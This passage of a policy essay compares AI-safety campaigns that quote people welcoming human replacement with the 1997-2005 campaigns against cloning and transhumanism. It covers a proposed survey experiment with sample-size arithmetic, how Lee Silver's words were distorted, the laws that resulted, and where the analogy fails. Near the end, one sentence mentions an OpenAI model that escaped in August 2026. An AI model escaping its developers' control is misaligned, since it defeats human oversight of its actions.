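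The main question should describe a specific law and a drawback, such as slower medical progress. Researchers should also ask people to rank AI among other issues, give them a chance to email a legislator, and question them again a month later.

How many people would this take? Suppose 60% of the arm with no message supports the law, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 64%. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect that isn't there, and they want an 80% chance (called 80% power) of finding one that is. Those two choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the size of each arm:

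n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.64 × 0.36) ÷ (0.64 − 0.60)²

The first part is 7.84. The second, which measures how much answers vary by chance, is 0.4704, and the last is 0.0016. This gives about 2,300 people per arm, or 9,200 in all. Battiston and colleagues recruited more than that, so an experiment of this size is feasible.

Comparing the messages with each other requires more participants. If the danger warning raises support to 64% and the successionist quotation raises it to 66%, researchers would need nearly 9,000 people in each of those two arms to have the same chance of detecting the gap, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample needed. If only a quarter of participants took part in the follow-up, as in Battiston and colleagues' study, researchers would also have to start with about 9,000 per arm to have 2,300 left.

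If a successionist quotation did no better than showing people no message, with 2,300 people per arm, campaigners would have good reason to stop using it for recruitment. If it did clearly better than no message but about as well as the danger warning, they could use the warning and avoid arguments about who said what. They would have a real case for using the quotations if these beat both, especially on emails sent and on opinions a month later.

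Researchers should also ask participants at the end what share of people who build AI would accept human extinction. Nobody knows the true figure, but Critch guessed it was no more than 10%. If the quotations lead some participants to think it is half the industry, and only those participants become more supportive of regulation, then the message works by misleading them.

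## What campaigns against transhumanism and cloning achieved

Between about 1997 and 2005, religious conservatives, secular conservatives and left-wing critics of biotechnology campaigned to stop people from cloning humans or redesigning their descendants. Like AI safety campaigners now, they warned that enthusiasts wanted to replace humanity, and they quoted the enthusiasts as evidence. Some of the measures they asked for became law.

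The campaigns began after Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. It seemed likely that somebody would soon try to clone a person. Most of the campaigners also opposed germline modification, changing the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos so that later generations inherit the change.

### Four cases against a posthuman future

Transhumanists called these writers bioconservatives, because they opposed using biotechnology to alter or enhance human nature. Their reasons differed more than the label suggests.

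Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher, argued in a 1997 essay that our disgust at cloning expresses a wisdom we can't fully put into words. He feared the success of efforts to master human nature more than their failure, because he thought success would make people comfortable and shallow. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes his prediction that "Promethean man will become a contented cow".

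The political scientist Francis Fukuyama worried about equality, arguing in his 2002 book *Our Posthuman Future* that equal rights rest on something all humans share, which he called Factor X. When the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight thinkers to name the world's most dangerous idea, Fukuyama (2004) answered with *Transhumanism*, in which he asked what rights enhanced people would claim over those left behind. He also argued that our good and bad traits are linked, so people without aggression couldn't defend themselves. He expected few converts to transhumanism, but thought people would "nibble" at drugs and genetic tests that each looked reasonable.

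Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, was concerned with meaning, and argued in *Enough* (2003) that a runner whose parents had bought her genes for endurance could never be sure that her victories were her own. He wanted humanity to decide that it was already good enough.

The lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi went furthest towards legislation. Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, published a draft treaty and defended it like this:

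1. People who can clone a child will soon want to improve the copy.
2. If that works, a new species or subspecies will emerge.
3. Its members will probably look down on ordinary humans, who will see them as a threat.
4. One side may then enslave or slaughter the other.

"Protecting the Endangered Human", a 2002 paper, called species-altering experiments "potential weapons of mass destruction". It also argued that no scientist or company has the moral warrant to redesign humans, and that only a body representing everyone on the planet should decide. Campaigners now make the same consent argument about AI.

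### How they quoted the enthusiasts

The Center for Genetics and Society, a progressive group in California, kept a web page of quotations much like ControlAI's, titled *Advocates of Species-Altering Technologies*. It quotes Gregory Stock of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had organised a 1998 conference on germline engineering that nearly 1,000 people attended. Stock says that "we will seize control of our own evolution" and compares a child's artificial chromosome to software that parents will want to upgrade. The page also quotes James Watson, who shared a Nobel prize for discovering the structure of DNA, asking what is wrong with making better human beings.

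The same page quotes Richard Lynn, who spoke of "phasing out" the peoples of "incompetent cultures", and Glayde Whitney, who wrote a foreword for a former Ku Klux Klan leader. The Center tells readers about Whitney's racist writings but lists both men under the same heading as Stock. Readers new to the subject could easily conclude that wanting to choose a child's genes and wanting to phase out whole peoples are the same opinion.

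Bill Joy's *Wired* essay, *Why the future doesn't need us*, was the closest to today's argument, because it was partly about robots. Joy (2000), who was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted Hans Moravec's claim that biological species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". Moravec expected robot industries to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans couldn't afford to live. Joy also included Moravec's qualification that governments could tax the robots and keep humans in comfort, perhaps for a long while. Joy found his colleague Danny Hillis, a computer designer, disturbingly calm. Hillis told him over dinner that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

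Joy showed his friends a passage about humanity drifting into dependence on machines until it could no longer switch them off, then watched their reaction when they learned that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it. The exercise made a point about judging arguments separately from the people who make them. Campaigners who quote successionists mostly ask their audience not to separate the two.

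Joy wanted scientists to give up some lines of research altogether. His own case rested on his fear of technologies that can copy themselves, and of companies with a great deal of money to make from them, not on anyone's motives.

### One quotation, from a story to a prediction

Lee Silver, a Princeton geneticist, was the most quotable enthusiast. His 1997 book *Remaking Eden* contains a scene set in 2350, which he retold in a newspaper article, *It's not the meek who will inherit* (Silver, 1998). In the scene, a tenth of Americans, the "GenRich", carry synthetic genes and run the economy and the media. The rest, the "Naturals", work in low-paid jobs. Couples from the two classes are usually infertile, and scientists in the story predict that the classes will be separate species by 3000 if genetic technology keeps advancing at the same rate.

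Silver then breaks from the story to tell readers not to dismiss it as science fiction. He argues that no government could stop the technology, because a clinic would need only ordinary medical equipment and parents would be eager customers. But he ends the article by warning that many separate choices could perhaps produce "a polarised humanity more horrific than even Huxley could imagine".

Prospect's *Two tiers for the future* soon printed the scene without the warning. In *The New Eugenics*, an essay for activists, Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society described the book as her first encounter with "techno-eugenic enthusiasm" (Darnovsky 2000). The Center's quotation page then joined fragments from five pages of the book into one paragraph. It changed the narrator's statement that the GenRich "all carry synthetic genes" to "[will] all carry", which turned a character's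 description into a forecast by Silver. It also put "[Eventually]" where the scientists in the story had said "if".

A more serious change appears in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Mainstream Advocates*, which says Silver argues that a future divided between GenRich and Naturals is "inevitable…whether we like it or not". In the Center's own longer quotation, "inevitable" describes the use of the technology and "whether we like it or not" describes the power of the global marketplace, not the division of humanity.

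Annas and colleagues were more careful, and reported that Silver thought the technologies were unstoppable but not necessarily desirable. They then said that "something like" his scenario would unfold, and added the slavery and slaughter themselves. In Silver's article the Naturals are poor, but nobody kills them. GMWatch's *The biotechnology culture clash* (2006) introduced him simply as the man who had "famously predicted" two species of humans.

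The campaign's portrayal of Silver was partly fair. He did think people would use the technology whatever the law said, and the Center also quoted his warning that unrestrained global capitalism might leave "a severed humanity". But it listed that warning under "advocates". Silver favoured the technology but feared one of its possible effects, and the campaign made him seem to welcome that effect. Quoting only the word "bootloader" from Musk's 2014 post misrepresents him in the same way.

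### Bostrom's reply

Nick Bostrom, then the best-known academic defender of transhumanism, wrote that bioconservatives had two fears: that becoming posthuman would degrade us, and that posthumans would endanger everyone else.

On degradation, Bostrom answered Kass that nature's gifts include cancer and dementia, so naturalness is a poor guide to what we should keep. He also objected to Kass's use of *Brave New World*, because the rulers in Aldous Huxley's novel deliberately stunt people rather than enhance them. Bostrom calls this "the exact antithesis of the transhumanist proposal".

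Bostrom's objection to "alarmist pictures" amounts to a complaint of caricature, and it is only half fair. Kass was predicting where the technology would lead, and good intentions don't refute a prediction. But Kass also called the outcome inevitable, and Bostrom is right that Kass gave little support for that claim.

Bostrom thought a continuum of differently modified people was much more likely than two species. He pointed out that the tallest 90% of the population could already gang up and enslave the shortest 10%, but laws and institutions prevent it. The comparison works for modest enhancements but less well for beings capable enough to outwit those institutions, as Bostrom partly concedes. He says that anyone planning to launch a superintelligence should have to make a strong case that doing so is safer than the alternative. Annas and colleagues put a similar burden of proof on anyone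 who wanted to clone people or alter their descendants. The two sides therefore disagreed more about which technologies were dangerous enough to require such proof than about the principle itself.

Bostrom (2004) had already answered Fukuyama in *Transhumanism*, arguing that people can be equal under the law without sharing an essence, since we wouldn't deny rights to a conscious, moral visitor from space. He admits to "occasional rhetorical overreaches" on his own side. Fukuyama had joked that transhumanists were about the last group he would like to see live forever, and Bostrom overreached by presenting this as a wish for their deaths.

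Bioconservatives had the same grievance. In Darnovsky and Greely's *All in the Genes* (2008), Darnovsky objects that the law professor Hank Greely described her organisation as attached to naturalness, when it had always based its case on social justice and equality.

The attacks also gave transhumanists an audience. Bioethics Today's *Transhumanism* judged that Fukuyama had done more than any of the movement's supporters to bring it into public debate. The US President's Council on Bioethics, on which Fukuyama sat, later commissioned an essay on dignity from Bostrom. Campaigners who make Sutton or Faggella famous also risk giving their ideas an audience.

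### What became law

| Date | Body | Decision | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Council of Europe | The Oviedo Convention forbids changing the genes of a person's descendants; a 1998 protocol forbids cloning people | Binding on the roughly 30 countries that ratified it |
| July 2001 | US House of Representatives | Passed a ban on all human cloning, 265–162 | None, because the Senate didn't pass it |
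| August 2001 | President George W. Bush | Limited federal money for embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed | In force until 2009; private research was unaffected |
| July 2002 | President's Council on Bioethics | Unanimously opposed cloning to produce children; backed a four-year moratorium on cloning for research, 10–7 | Advisory |
| February 2003 | US House of Representatives | Passed the ban again, 241–155 | None, for the same reason |
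| March 2005 | UN General Assembly | Called on countries to prohibit human cloning, 84–34 with 37 abstentions | None |

The Oviedo Convention is the strongest result. *Germline Engineering and Human Rights* notes that the convention is unusual among binding human rights treaties because it is concerned with the species as well as individuals and society. Finegan (2016) counts it as regional "hard" law, unlike the UN declaration.

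The treaty that Annas and colleagues drafted was never adopted, but many countries passed similar laws. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2020-2021 Report on Activities* (2022), more than 70 countries have policies that prohibit heritable genome editing. In the United States, Congress has blocked it indirectly since the end of 2015. A clause in the annual spending bill bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

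These rules haven't stopped everyone. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court later jailed him for three years. Silver's prediction that customers would travel has partly come true. Emma McDonald Kennedy of the Center for Genetics and Society wrote in November 2026 that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer "three-person IVF", a technique that US law prohibits.

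### How embryo research split the alliance

Almost nobody in the US Congress defended cloning babies, yet Congress failed to ban it because members disagreed about cloning embryos for research. Scientists hoped to take stem cells from cloned embryos a few days old, which would destroy the embryos, and use the cells to study or treat disease.

Many religious conservatives regarded the embryo as a human life. They thought a law that banned only cloned babies was worse than no law, because it would let scientists clone embryos but require them to kill the embryos afterward. Many progressives supported abortion rights and medical research and did not share this objection. Some still wanted a moratorium on research cloning, because it would require eggs from large numbers of women and a stock of cloned embryos would make it easier for someone to implant one.

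The House passed the broad ban both times. In the Senate, one group wanted the same broad ban and another wanted to ban only the cloning of babies, and neither got the 60 votes it needed. UN members disagreed over the same question. France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning babies in 2001, but the United States, the Vatican and others insisted that it cover research cloning too. In 2003 a UN committee voted 80–79 to postpone the decision. The declaration that eventually passed asks countries to prohibit cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity, so a country that considers research cloning compatible with human dignity can still allow it.

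Disagreement over embryo research kept Britain and Germany from signing even the Oviedo Convention. Britain thought the convention's rules on it were too strict, and Germany thought they were too lax.

A narrower agreement was available. The draft by Annas and colleagues banned only pregnancies and left research to each country. It included suggestions for keeping the two separate, such as forbidding fertility doctors to possess cloned embryos. The Center for Genetics and Society's *New Technologies* (2002) likewise listed only two "minimal core policies", bans on creating human clones and on inheritable genetic modification. Most parties to the dispute accepted both bans.

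### What the quotations contributed

The order of events suggests that the quotations had little to do with the strongest laws. Diplomats adopted the text of the Oviedo Convention in November 1996, before the public had heard of Dolly and before Silver's book came out. Polls taken within weeks of the news about Dolly found that about nine in ten Americans already opposed cloning people, so campaigners did not need to quote Silver or Stock to persuade them.

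The most influential argument was about safety. Annas and colleagues report that only 3–5% of attempts to clone animals led to a successful pregnancy, and that a third of the offspring died shortly before or after birth. They say the danger to women and children was enough to justify their treaty without the argument about genocide. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences unanimously recommended a ban for the same reason. Even the President's Council on Bioethics, in its 2004 report on reproductive technologies, put the health and well-being of the people directly affected first among the goods at stake.

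Safety also explains why the campaigns failed to stop some technologies. Fukuyama's 2004 essay warned about mood-altering drugs, muscle boosters and prenatal screening as well as gene therapy. The Council's book *Beyond Therapy* (2003) discussed using biotechnology to improve healthy people but recommended no legislation. Doctors could give most of these products to patients without obvious harm, people wanted them, and governments didn't ban them as steps towards a posthuman future.

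Joy's essay is the closest precedent, and an even more discouraging one. It quoted a successionist about robots in a magazine that technologists read, and it became famous, but no law followed and no government gave up the research. In 2003 Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology, one of the fields that had frightened Joy. This was one essay, not an organised campaign, and intelligent robots were a long way off in 2000, so it doesn't prove that quoting successionists fails.

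Another kind of quotation may have helped, in which people announced their own immediate plans instead of describing the year 2350. In 2001 the fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panos Zavos announced that they would clone babies for infertile couples. The Raelians, a religious group that regards cloning as a route to immortality, had set up a company to clone humans. Zavos and the Raelians' leader testified to Congress in March, and the House passed its first cloning ban four months later. This suggests that AI campaigners would do better to quote companies that say they intend to build superintelligence than to quote philosophers who would welcome it, though the timing is only weak evidence that the cloners' statements led to the ban.

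Laws are only part of the reason that nobody has produced a verified human clone. The United States never passed a federal ban on cloning people, although regulators and some American states restricted it. Cloning was also difficult, dangerous and of little use to most parents.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Lawmakers could ban cloning by banning one act, placing a cloned embryo in a womb. Annas and colleagues wrote each of their two main prohibitions in a single sentence. AI development has no comparable act to ban, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. A limit on the size of training runs would be clear, but size only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is.

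AI may be easier to police, however. Silver thought governments could control nuclear weapons because the materials were scarce and a bomb programme cost billions, whereas anybody could equip a clinic. By his test, a leading AI model is currently more like the bomb. Joy expected that robotics would not need large facilities, which has been wrong so far but will become right if training gets much cheaper.

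The biotechnology industry gave up cloning babies easily because it wasn't selling that service. The main American society of fertility specialists, which usually resisted regulation, opposed human cloning but warned Congress not to criminalise valid research. By contrast, the leading AI companies would have to give up the product they are competing to build. Stock argued that a treaty on germline engineering would fail because every country could profit by breaking it. Few countries have tried to profit from germline engineering, perhaps because the market is so small, but his argument is much stronger for AI.

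Congress could argue about cloning for years with little consequence because the technology hardly advanced. In 1997 a US advisory commission proposed a moratorium of up to five years. Annas and colleagues observed that it would have expired by 2002, when scientists had learned mainly that cloning people was still unsafe. AI models, by contrast, improve within months. If the Senate deadlocked over superintelligence for as long as it did over cloning, developers would probably decide the matter before senators did.

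Dolly the sheep made cloning feel real to the public overnight, and people could see what was wrong with it without hearing any philosophy. Americans worry about AI too, but few base their vote on it. The nearest equivalent to Dolly may be the escaped OpenAI model that horrified focus groups in August 2026.

Some members of today's pro-human coalition took part in the earlier debates over transhumanism and cloning. In 2003, the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative institute in Washington, published the first issue of *The New Atlantis*, which included an essay by Kass on perfecting the body. The journal has since signed the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration, as have the Center's president, Ryan T. Anderson, and one of its fellows, Clare Morell. Jaron Lanier, who published a manifesto in 2000 against the belief that people are merely patterns of information, has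 also signed it.

Transhumanists have changed more than their opponents, and those who agreed about genetic enhancement have split over AI. Bostrom thanked both Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky for their comments on his 2005 paper. Hanson now argues against banning advanced AI, while Yudkowsky's institute campaigns for a treaty to stop it. An AI safety campaign that treats transhumanism as the enemy would therefore drive away some of its most committed allies.

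The National Academy panel said that governments should reconsider a ban on cloning babies only if a new scientific review found the procedure likely to be safe and a broad national dialogue supported a change. This wording kept people with different beliefs together, because someone who thinks cloning is always wrong can support such a ban alongside someone who only wants cloning to be safe. FLI's statement on superintelligence sets almost the same two conditions.

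The cloning ban failed in the Senate in 2002 because many of its supporters preferred no law to a narrow one. So far, nobody in the AI coalition seems to think a temporary ban on superintelligence would be worse than no ban. But Sanders and Casar's permanent ban could lose supporters who would vote for a conditional one. To avoid the same failure, the coalition should put the part everyone accepts into a separate bill.
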